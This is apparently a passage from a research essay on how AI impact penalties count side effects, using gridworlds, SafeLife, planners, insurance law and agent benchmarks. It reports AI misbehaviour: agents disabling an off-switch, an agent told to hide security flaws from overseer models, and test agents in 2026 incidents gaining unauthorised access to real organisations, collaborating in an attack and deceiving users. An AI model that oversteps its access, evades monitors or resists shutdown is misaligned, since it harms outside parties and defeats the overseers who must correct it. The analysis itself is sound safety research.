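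In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points and put the vase back on to break. This behaviour, called offsetting, occurs because the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent keeps losing reward while the actual vase is whole.

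The box world tests whether a penalty is sensitive to the size of an effect. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it aside. Even this second push can't be undone exactly, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both routes, and the agent given this penalty chose the corner with every baseline. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for the corner, since that push puts more states out of reach, and the agent given this penalty took the longer route.

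| World | Penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Leaves sushi | Leaves sushi | Leaves sushi |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Takes sushi | Leaves sushi | Leaves sushi |
| Vase | Relative reachability, discounted | Saves vase | Puts vase back | Saves vase |
| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Saves vase | Saves vase | Saves vase |
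| Box | Unreachability | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Aside | Aside | Aside |

Unreachability passes the sushi test only because the layout made its penalty constant. Undiscounted relative reachability avoids offsetting for a better reason, because an agent that has taken the vase off the belt can always put it back. The agent has not lost access to any state, so it has no penalty to remove by offsetting.

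### Paying for a fact or for an event

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) attributes offsetting to counting the same effect repeatedly. The inaction baseline penalises the agent for a single rescue at every later step on which the vase is still unbroken, whereas the stepwise baseline penalises it only once.

In philosophers' terms, the penalty applies to a standing fact in the first case and to an event in the second, though neither group of researchers uses those terms here. An invented ten-step episode illustrates the difference. Nothing changes unless the robot changes it, and the deviation is 1 if the vase's condition differs from the baseline and 0 if it doesn't.

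| When the robot pays | Breaks vase at step 3 | Breaks it at step 3, repairs it at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At every step, compared with inaction since the start | 8 | 2 |
| At every step, compared with inaction for that step only | 1 | 2 |
| Only at the end | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot is penalised on steps 3 to 10, or only on steps 3 and 4 if it repairs the vase on step 5. In the second row, it is penalised on step 3 because doing nothing would have left the vase whole. Repairing the vase on step 5 adds another point to the penalty, because doing nothing would have left it broken.

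The totals give the robot different incentives. If the penalty applies at every step while the vase is broken, the robot has a reason to repair it quickly, but also to delay any breakage, since breaking the vase at step 10 adds a penalty of only 1. If the penalty applies to each change, the robot has a reason not to make repairs, unless the designer counts only losses. If the penalty applies only to the final state, the robot can break, without penalty, anything it can mend before the end.

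The length of a time step matters too. If the designer divides the same episode into twenty shorter steps, the total for the standing fact rises from 8 to 16, while the other two totals for the unrepaired vase stay at 1.

Offsetting follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose the vase on the belt would have broken at step 4 of a twenty-step episode, and the agent loses a point for each step on which the vase's condition differs from the inaction baseline. If the agent saves the vase for good, it loses 17 points and scores 33 out of 50. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks at step 8, it loses only 4 points and scores 46. If the agent instead loses a point for each action that changes whether the vase will break, it scores 49 for saving the vase and 48 if it then puts the vase back.

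I don't think either way of penalising is right for every outcome. A robot that blocks a fire escape for eight hours does more harm than one that blocks it for an hour, so its penalty should grow with time. But breaking a vase early in the shift is not eight times as bad as breaking it near the end, so the penalty for that should not.

### Damage that comes later

The stepwise baseline has a gap, because it misses delayed damage, as in Krakovna's example of a vase placed on a conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues close the gap with inaction rollouts. They simulate doing nothing from the actual state onwards, do the same from the baseline state, and compare the two futures. The value of a state s becomes

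RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing, V is how well the agent could do from there, and the discount γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight.

Suppose V is 1 while the vase is whole, because the agent could still save it, and 0 once it has broken. If the belt breaks the vase after k steps, putting the vase on the belt lowers the value from 1 to 1 − γᵏ, so the penalty is γᵏ. With γ at 0.9, the penalty is 0.81 for a breakage two steps away and 0.35 for one ten steps away. The agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt and isn't penalised again when the vase breaks.

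This formula also gives the usual judgements about hastening and delaying if the designer counts only losses. Breaking a vase now that would have broken in ten steps incurs a penalty of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Postponing the breakage by ten steps incurs no penalty, because the vase's rollout value goes up. If the designer counts every difference, the formula gives postponing a penalty of 0.65 too, and it penalises the April rain for saving the forest until June.

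Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compare the two futures at a single later time. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, this is simpler to compute but misses any effect that comes after that time. By our reasoning it also misses hastening, because if the vase would have been broken by then anyway, breaking it early doesn't change the comparison.

Rollouts matter most for the off-switch. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, with staying on as the only auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch now is hardly better for that goal than waiting a step, since the agent could still disable it at the next one, so the penalty is only 1. If disabling the switch were compared with actually shutting down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 with their discount of 0.996. This is why their agent without rollouts disabled the switch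 in the simulation.

The off-switch experiment also shows a drawback of counting only losses. When Krakovna and colleagues used the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for every difference did not. Yet counting only losses also left repairs unpenalised and gave the right result on delays. A designer who wants all three results can't get them by applying one rule to every outcome, and may have to treat shutdown separately.

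### Planners that count different things

Klassen and colleagues compared ways of counting in planning problems, using their wildlife example with the oil-leaking truck and three adapted standard test domains. The agents in the three domains are aircraft that carry passengers, robots that paint floor tiles and hoists that move crates (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*). One agent carries out its plan, and the others may want to act afterwards.

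An ordinary planner ignored side effects. The other three each minimised one number, which was either the number of changed fluents, the number of other agents' policies that would no longer work, or the number of goals that other agents could no longer achieve. Every fluent, policy and goal had a weight of 1. The table gives totals for the ten distinct problems. For the planners that counted policies or goals, Klassen and colleagues report only the number that the planner was minimising.

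| What the planner minimised | Changed fluents | Blocked policies | Lost goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed fluents | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked policies | – | 11 | – |
| Lost goals | – | – | 1 |

Penalising changed fluents cut the number of changes by about a third but did much less to protect the other agents' goals. In the wildlife problem, the number of changed fluents fell from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three of their goals. In one of the floor-painting problems, it fell from 6 to 2, but another robot lost a goal it could still have achieved under the ordinary plan, so changing fewer fluents can leave another agent worse off.

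Klassen and colleagues are cautious about their numbers because they depend heavily on how many irreversible actions a domain contains and how closely the agents' goals are connected. Avoiding side effects also took longer. The ordinary planner needed about half a second per problem, while the others needed between 5 and 97 seconds for the same ten problems, not counting translation time.

### SafeLife

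*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent walks around a 26-by-26 grid, earning points for creating patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which fall apart if it disturbs a single cell.

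To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the level run for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and do the same for a copy in which the agent never acted. For each, they record how often each square contains each kind of cell. The score is the smallest total weight of changes that would turn one set of frequencies into the other. Moving a cell by D squares has a weight of tanh(D/5), which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five. Creating or destroying a cell has a weight of 1.

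This score doesn't require a decision about whether a green cell one square to the left is the old cell or a new one, because it counts that cell as about a fifth of a new one. The averages also deal with much of the chaos that worried Armstrong and Levinstein. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. The yellow pattern keeps changing, but its average density hardly does, so the score stays low if the agent leaves the pattern alone. The score isn't quite zero, because 1,000 samples leave a deviation of about 10% of the random cells.

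Wainwright and Eckersley's measure uses the cell as its unit, so a large pattern counts for more than a small one even if a person would call each a single object. They call the measure somewhat ad hoc, and *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also uses SafeLife, notes that it is hard to define a side-effect metric that suits many settings.

During training, Wainwright and Eckersley used a cruder penalty with a starting-state baseline. The agent lost λ points when a cell changed from its starting value and regained them if it restored the cell. For the vase that breaks at step 3 and is whole again at step 5, such a rule deducts 1 point and then returns it. Apart from discounting, the total is the same as if the penalty were applied only at the end.

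In levels without spawners, this penalty helped a little. With λ at 1, when the task was to remove red cells, damage to green patterns fell from 0.27 to 0.19 of the possible maximum, but performance also fell from 0.76 to 0.70. In levels with spawners, the penalty caused large-scale interference. With λ at 0.5, the deviation in the yellow patterns rose from 0.09, about what chance alone produces, to 0.91. The agents destroyed newly generated patterns to bring the board closer to its starting state.

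Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility on SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used random exploration to train a neural network that compresses what the agent sees into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to maximise that number. They did not tell the agent about green cells. Compared with the same learning method without a penalty, the agent caused 28% of the side effects in the easiest task, 39% in the task with spawners, 63% in a more crowded level and about 75% when it had to remove red cells. It also earned 11% more reward in the task with spawners.

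An agent with a simple penalty for cells that differ from their starting values did better on side effects in two of the levels without spawners, though it earned less reward. Both this penalty and the side-effect score count changed cells, and Turner and colleagues explain that the penalty closely tracks the score in a static level. In levels where spawners kept changing the board, the agent with this penalty wandered around and usually earned no reward.

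### Calibrating the weight with overseers

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, bring the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which are usually weaker models that score each action the agent might take. The penalty for an action a is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action. The agent chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each choice, λ changes by η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is the loss that the action caused, α is the rate of losses the designer will accept and η is the step size. The weight therefore goes up after a bad outcome and drifts down after good ones. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up no higher than α in the long run, provided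 that the default action is safe and that the overseers always score other actions at least slightly differently from it.

One experiment tested this on 300 real programming problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models each looked at the patch and four random files. Without oversight, 55.0% of the chosen patches had a planted flaw and 29.0% solved the problem. With α at 10%, the figures were 9.7% and 15.3%. Always choosing the least thorough patch gave 0% and 12.0%, so most of the safety came from giving up useful work.

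Another experiment used text adventure games in which a model labels each choice with up to 13 kinds of ethical violation. In one game, with a target violation rate of 10%, the rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. The loss is the number of labels a choice gets beyond the fewest that any available choice would have had. Killing, physical harm and intending harm are separate labels, so a single fatal stabbing could count three times, while a choice that kills ten people gets the killing label only once.

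One test is directly relevant to duplicate entries. The penalty is a sum, so it grows with the number of overseers. When the number of overseers rose from one to ten, λ fell to compensate, and with a target of 10% the rate of flawed patches went from 12.2% to 9.7%. Changing the default action also made little difference, with rates between 9.8% and 11.1%.

Calibration can correct for duplicates only when they raise every penalty alike. Suppose two overseers check style and one checks security. Patch A is harmless but oddly written and changes both style scores by 0.3, while patch B has a security flaw and changes the security score by 0.5. The penalties are 0.6 and 0.5, so if the patches are equally useful, the agent prefers B at every positive λ. As B causes losses, calibration raises λ until the agent chooses the default instead, without ever trying A. The designer gets her target loss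 rate but misses a good patch because she counted style twice.

The loss itself may also ignore the size of a harm. In a small simulation, Overman and Bayati had an agent cross a grid full of animals whose numbers rose in summer and fell in winter, and recorded for each step only whether it harmed any. They compared their adjusting agent with one that used attainable utility at a fixed weight. In sample runs of 70 steps, the adjusting agent harmed fewer animals in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), for a total of 116 against 107. Yet over longer tests the two agents had almost the same rate of harmful steps, 22.9% and 22.5%. That rate does not measure how many animals were harmed. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

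### The same world described twice

Our calculations predict that an agent can change its behaviour when the designer changes only the description of the world. None of these experiments tests that prediction directly.

The SafeLife study comes nearest to testing how an agent's way of dividing up the world affects its side effects. Turner and colleagues kept the levels the same and varied how many numbers the network used to summarise the agent's view, from 1 to 64. In most settings, a more detailed summary led to more side effects. But goals based on more detailed summaries were also harder to learn, so the agent may have had a worse estimate of its penalty. They also replaced the network with a random summary of the view. This cut side effects by 48% in the task with spawners, compared with 61% for the network, but didn't reduce them in the task of removing red cells. The choice of summary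 clearly affects side effects, although these results don't separate how the agent divides up the world from how well it learns.

Klassen and colleagues added one or two irrelevant duplicates of every object except the agents to a crate-moving problem. All the side-effect counts stayed the same, but the translation time for the planner that counts fluents rose from 0.9 seconds to almost 50. However, the duplicates were new objects in the world, whereas giving an existing crate a second name would change only the description.

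Small worlds make it easy to see why an agent misbehaves, but they leave out most of what makes counting hard. Each of Krakovna's three worlds has only one object to protect, so the experiments never test whether a penalty distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred. The agent can also simulate perfectly what would have happened if it had done nothing. The hidden score already defines what counts as a side effect, so the results can show whether an agent avoids breaking the vase but not whether the wet carpet should have counted separately.

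An experimenter could test redescription in a world of this size, using our earlier example of the vase and the two lamps. They would train the robot once with a state that records only what is broken, and once with a state that also records which of nine places the vase is in. The test is whether the robot switches from breaking the vase to breaking the lamps. But a learning agent might not behave as we calculated. Krakovna's agent estimated reachability only from the moves it had already made, so a robot that had rarely pushed the vase would undercount the positions it would lose by breaking it.

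## How people, a court and AI evaluators count outcomes

The researchers who ran these simulations decided in advance what counted as a side effect. Psychologists, judges and people who investigate AI agents have also had to count outcomes, and their records show how much the total can depend on the question they were asking.

### Jumps, films and billiard balls

People seem able to tell events apart before they can talk. In *Infants' Individuation and Enumeration of Actions*, Karen Wynn (1996) repeatedly showed some six-month-old babies a puppet jumping twice, and others a puppet jumping three times, until they lost interest. When she then showed them both, the babies looked longer at the number of jumps they hadn't seen before. In a second experiment, the puppet wagged its head between jumps so that there were no pauses to rely on, and the babies still distinguished two jumps from three.

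Three jumps also contain more jumping than two, so longer looking doesn't prove that the babies were counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on events puts "count" in quotation marks when it describes this ability. Jumps are also easy to count, because they are all alike and happen one after another, but the four reports about the vase describe different changes that happen almost at once.

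Adults can divide the same scene in more than one way. In *Attribution and the Unit of Perception of Ongoing Behavior* (1973), Darren Newtson asked people to watch a film and press a button whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. He told some viewers to mark the smallest units that seemed natural and others to mark the largest. The first group marked more actions. Viewers also switched to smaller units after someone in the film did something unexpected.

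In *Perceiving, Remembering, and Communicating Structure in Events* (2001), Jeffrey Zacks, Barbara Tversky and Gowri Iyer had viewers divide films of everyday activities, such as making a bed and washing dishes, once into large units and once into small ones. The boundaries of the large units fell close to those of small units more often than they would have by chance. This suggests that people group small events into larger ones.

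A designer could use this method to decide how many outcomes to penalise, but her instructions to the viewers would affect the result. Suppose the robot loses one point for each event they mark. If she asks for the largest units, they mark one event for the vase mishap and one for unplugging the freezer, so the robot loses the same number of points for each. If she asks for the smallest, they mark a bump, a fall, a breakage and a spill for the vase, but a tug and a disconnection for the freezer, so the robot loses twice as many points for the vase. If Newtson's result about surprises also holds here, the robot will lose more points for whatever it does just after startling someone.

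Davidson and Goldman disagreed about how to count actions, and both claimed some support from ordinary intuition. Joseph Ulatowski (2012) tested those intuitions in *Act Individuation* and found that people's answers depended on whether the outcome was morally good or bad, so neither philosopher's rule fits all of them. A penalty based on such answers could count the same harm twice. Suppose people see two actions where they would have seen one if nobody had been hurt, and the designer also gives injuries three times the normal weight. The penalty is then six times as large, because the injury increases both the number of actions and the weight.

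People don't seem to choose between coarse and fine outcomes when they judge causes. In *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgments for Physical Events* (2021), Tobias Gerstenberg, Noah Goodman and colleagues showed people clips of colliding billiard balls. In the simplest clips, ball A hits ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. One group judged whether B would have gone through without A, and another judged how much A had caused the result. The more certain the first group was that the result would have been different without A, the more the second group said that A had caused it.

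Clips with more balls required a more complicated model. Gerstenberg and colleagues distinguished whether the outcome would have occurred without a ball from how it occurred, such as when and where B went through the gate. A ball can affect how the outcome occurs without affecting whether it occurs. They also asked whether a ball would have been enough to cause the outcome if the other possible causes had been absent. A combination of these considerations fitted people's judgements better than whether the outcome would have occurred without the ball alone did.

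By the three tests, neither of the robots that hit the vase together affects whether it breaks, but each affects how it breaks, and each blow would have been enough by itself. The third robot, which only shakes the floor, also affects how the vase breaks, but the shaking would not have been enough to break it. A designer who wants to match human judgement therefore needs more than one description of the outcome, but she doesn't have to add the descriptions together as separate harms, because the participants were judging one ball's part in one result.

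### One attack or two?

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew an airliner into the north tower of the World Trade Center, and about 17 minutes later others flew a second into the south tower. A company run by the developer Larry Silverstein had leased the buildings that July and arranged about $3.5 billion of property insurance per "occurrence", divided among roughly two dozen insurers. If the attacks counted as two occurrences rather than one, the insurers owed up to about $7 billion.

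Nobody disputed that a single plot had led to two crashes, in different places and at different times. Under Quine's rule, the crashes are two events, and the whole attack, which fills both regions of space and time, is a third. Someone who accepts all three still has to ask which of them the insurance contract refers to.

Most of the insurers had not issued final policies by September, so the courts had to work out which wording each had accepted. A form from Silverstein's broker, Willis, defined an occurrence as all the losses attributable to one cause or to "one series of similar causes". In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the attack was one occurrence under this definition. A form from the insurer Travelers didn't define the word, and the court held that its meaning in that form was ambiguous and that a jury would have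 to decide what the parties had intended.

In 2004, a jury found that most of the insurers in a first trial had agreed to the broker's form. In a second trial, the jury found two occurrences for nine insurers whose cover did not include that definition. This raised those insurers' maximum liability from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, and the most that Silverstein could collect from all the insurers to about $4.6 billion. The attack could consistently count as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others because they had agreed to count different things.

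The policyholder's own broker supplied the wording that reduced the payout. A broad definition can also help a policyholder, because she usually has to pay a fixed amount of each loss herself (the deductible). Suppose a shelf of ten vases falls, and her policy has a deductible of $40 and a limit of $600 for each occurrence.

| Value of each vase | Payout if the fall is one occurrence | Payout if each breakage is an occurrence |
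|---|---|---|
| $50 | $460 | $100 |
| $500 | $600 | $4,600 |

She wants the insurer to count one occurrence if the vases are cheap and ten if they are expensive. Neither she nor the insurer can be trusted to decide how to count the occurrences after the shelf has fallen.

An impact penalty with a threshold or a cap has the same problem. Suppose a robot knocks over ten vases and loses a point for each one that breaks, up to a maximum of five per accident. If the designer treats the whole fall as one accident, the robot can break the last five vases without losing more points. If she treats each breakage as a separate accident, the cap never applies.

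The broker's definition counts losses with similar causes as one, and a designer could sensibly count software faults the same way. If one mistake in a robot's program makes it break a vase in each of a thousand homes, she has one fault to repair. But a thousand people have lost a vase, and a penalty for one occurrence would ignore 999 of them. The court didn't have to consider this choice because it was enforcing an agreement about money. A robot's designer has no such agreement, so she can't settle the number of outcomes by finding out what the parties meant.

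### What one changed record stands for

Software agents are easier to check than robots, because a computer can compare a database before and after a task. AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, did this for 750 tasks in simulated apps, such as those for email, shopping and payments. For each task, they wrote tests that check the final database for the requested changes and for any other changes, which they call collateral damage. The agent passes only if it made the requested changes and no others, so an agent that orders the right item but also returns an old one fails.

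An agent passes a task only if it passes every test, so it fails whether it makes one unwanted change or a hundred. The rule is reasonable for deciding whether an agent completed a task properly. As an impact penalty, it would have the same drawback as the rule for Wang and colleagues' tutor, because a second mistake would add nothing to the penalty.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes several newer tests, which differ in what they check and when. ToolSandbox (2025) scores an agent at intermediate milestones as well as at the end. ClawsBench (2026) gives agents mock mail, calendar and document services, and its developers found unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs even when the agents had full supporting software.

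Kovalenko and Redchych's own test, EffectWorld, relies on labels for the tools an agent can use. Its office domain has 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool has one of four labels:

- A pure tool only calculates something from what the agent gives it, such as the date of next Friday.
- A read tool looks something up without changing it.
- A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
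- A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

Sending an email is destructive by this definition, although it only adds a message to the mailbox. Kovalenko and Redchych say they classify actions by their consequences, and the recipients have already read the email. The database contains one new record whether the agent wrote to one person or to the whole company.

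Each tool also has a label for whether using it twice leaves the same state as using it once. Cancelling an order twice does, but sending the same email twice does not. The next table applies three ways of counting to invented cases.

| What the agent does | Calls | Records changed at the end | Other people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one email to 200 people | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Sends the same email twice to one person | 2 | 2 | 1 |
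| Marks three private tasks as complete in one batch | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cancels the same order from one shop twice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes a private note and restores it exactly | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer counts changed records, marking the three tasks gets the largest penalty, although it affects nobody else. If she counts people reached, the email to 200 people gets by far the largest penalty. If she counts calls, that email gets a lower penalty than cancelling an order twice.

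The last case raises the same problem as the vase that a robot breaks and mends. Comparing the database before and after would miss the deletion, but Kovalenko and Redchych replay the agent's recorded calls and check each one. A record passes if the user confirmed every destructive call beforehand, the agent didn't repeat any write that would create a duplicate, and it read the current state before changing it. On one set of test tasks, they counted 94 deletions and sent messages that the user hadn't confirmed, all by a model not trained for this. The method still counts an email to the whole company as a single violation.

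Agents often repeat a write when they don't know whether their first attempt worked. Lia and Dipta distinguished retries that duplicate an effect from those that don't. In a later study by Li (2026), cited by Kovalenko and Redchych, advanced agents repeated the write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Attaching a key that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request cut the rate from 28% to 4% in one comparison. The system treats two requests with the same key as one, so the key is in effect a rule for individuation.

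Someone still has to supply the labels and keys. Many tools are already labelled as read-only or destructive, but according to Kovalenko and Redchych, a census of 98,291 tools found these labels too coarse to show what a call does to the outside world. The models they trained asked for confirmation when using familiar tools but often didn't with new ones, apparently because they had learned which tool names required it. A designer who wants to penalise the email to 200 people as 200 outcomes has to record who received it, because she can't get that number by comparing mailbox states alone.

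### Nineteen actions, ten runs, one incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

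UK AISI warned that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The investigators described the four most significant behaviours and called the whole episode one incident. The total is 19, 10, 4 or 1, depending on whether we count actions, runs, highlighted behaviours or incidents. OpenAI called the cases "events" and reported that its model was involved in two of the 19.

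The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts activities, such as walking uphill, with accomplishments, such as climbing a mountain. Any part of a walk uphill is also walking uphill, so we can divide it into as many parts as we like, but half of a climb to the summit isn't a climb to the summit. This helps to explain why investigators can count completed steps, such as each message sent, more reliably than stretches of "unsanctioned activity".

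The choice of unit also affects the comparison between the two models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected Mythos 5 runs, and the other figures follow from AISI's totals.

| Measure | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 |
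| Actions per run | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Actions per affected run | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Mythos 5 is about seven times worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on both affected runs and actions per run. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly worse on actions per affected run, but its figure comes from a single run, so we can infer almost nothing about the model from it.

The number of affected runs is probably the fairest basis for comparing the models. AISI set the number of runs, whereas the number of actions depends on how finely its investigators divided what the agents did. Suppose one agent takes eight forbidden steps in pursuit of one aim, and in another test eight agents take one step each. Both tests have eight actions, but the second gives more reason to expect the behaviour again. AISI's runs weren't completely independent, though, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

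An impact penalty might have missed the incident. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the most serious attempts failed, in one case because a person reviewing the agent's work refused to approve it. A penalty based only on the state of the world before and after would be small for an attempt that someone else had stopped. The investigators instead assessed what harm each action could have caused. To do the same, a designer would have to compare the likely consequences at the moment the agent acted, as the penalties with inaction rollouts try to do.

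### Organisations, systems and agents

A few days before AISI published its findings, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during cybersecurity tests that should have been isolated from the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts six runs as three incidents, affecting three organisations. It treats four of the runs as one incident because they used the same test and reached the same organisation.

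| Unit | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Organisations accessed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Systems that ran the model's code | Not reported | 15 | Not reported |
| Targets scanned | Not reported | Not reported | About 9,000 |

The three models are level if we count incidents or organisations. Opus 4.7 is the worst if we count runs, and Mythos 5 has the largest reported number of affected systems. Citing the 9,000 targets to single out the research model would be misleading, because scanning a target is much less serious than breaking into it and the report has no comparable figures for the other two models.

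Anthropic's count of three organisations also leaves out the owners of 14 of the 15 systems, although code they hadn't asked for ran on those systems. Anthropic did count the owner of the remaining system, a security company that the model went on to access further.

Anthropic did not use any of these totals to decide which case was worst. In July, it judged that Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious impact, because the model had obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September, after studying the models' reasoning, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had gone to great lengths despite considerable evidence that its surroundings were real. These judgements are compatible, because the first is about damage, which is all an impact penalty is meant to measure, and the second is about how the model behaved.

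The September report also raised the total to four incidents, seven runs and four models. Anthropic's first search had covered 141,006 runs, or about 23,500 for each run in which a model gained unauthorised access. The wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 69 million for each such run. The rate seems to have fallen by a factor of almost 3,000, even though Anthropic had found another case, because the wider search included many transcripts unrelated to cybersecurity. A rate is useful only if the runs in the denominator gave the agent some opportunity to cause the outcome.

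Anthropic later tried to compare models under the same conditions by recreating parts of the incidents in simulation. In one of these tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are a better basis for ranking the models than the number of real incidents, which depends on which model happened to be in a faulty test. But Anthropic cautions that the models always described their surroundings as simulated, correctly in this case, before doing harm.

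Other organisations may combine the same incidents further. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents covers the access to all three organisations in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so anyone counting entries would count one where Anthropic counted three.

The difference is much larger for OpenAI's agents, which attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used a shared message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

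If we compare this attack with Anthropic's July report, Anthropic has three times as many incidents and three times as many affected organisations as OpenAI, but about 700 OpenAI agents took part, compared with six of Anthropic's. Neither comparison fairly measures the two companies' safety, because METR left OpenAI's earlier incidents out of its investigation and the agents in Anthropic's cases each worked alone.

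The proportion of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents we include. About 58% of those that had found the message board joined, and many agents there had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of them joined, but that total includes agents that never had the same opportunity.

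It is also unclear whether 700 agents should count as 700 wrongdoers. METR counts each run as an agent, even when several are copies of one model working on the same task. This helps to show how the attack developed, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty. If the designer penalised each agent for the whole attack, one attack would be counted 700 times. A but-for test might not penalise most of them at all, because the attack would have gone ahead if any single one of them had been absent.

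Selection can change a total as much as the choice of unit does. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests, but included only those it considered most interesting after a quick review. If it had included 100 of them instead of 18, the total would have been 126.

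The public cases include 13 from Mythos Preview and seven from Opus 4.7, both Anthropic models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. The 21 Anthropic cases came from long reports that the company chose to publish, so the counts don't show that its models misbehave more often. A company that disclosed nothing would add no public cases. A regulator that fined companies for each published incident would give them a reason to publish fewer, much as a penalty based on an agent's own beliefs gives it a reason not to look at the broken vase.

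METR reports how serious the cases are separately from the total. It grades each one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight would have been needed to stop or detect the agent. Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. The grades separate a minor shortcut from a serious deception without requiring METR to decide how many shortcuts are as bad as one deception. A designer does have to decide, because her penalty has to be a single number. She could give the four levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, or 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Five cases at the lowest level would outweigh one at the highest under the first scheme, but it would take more than a thousand under the second.
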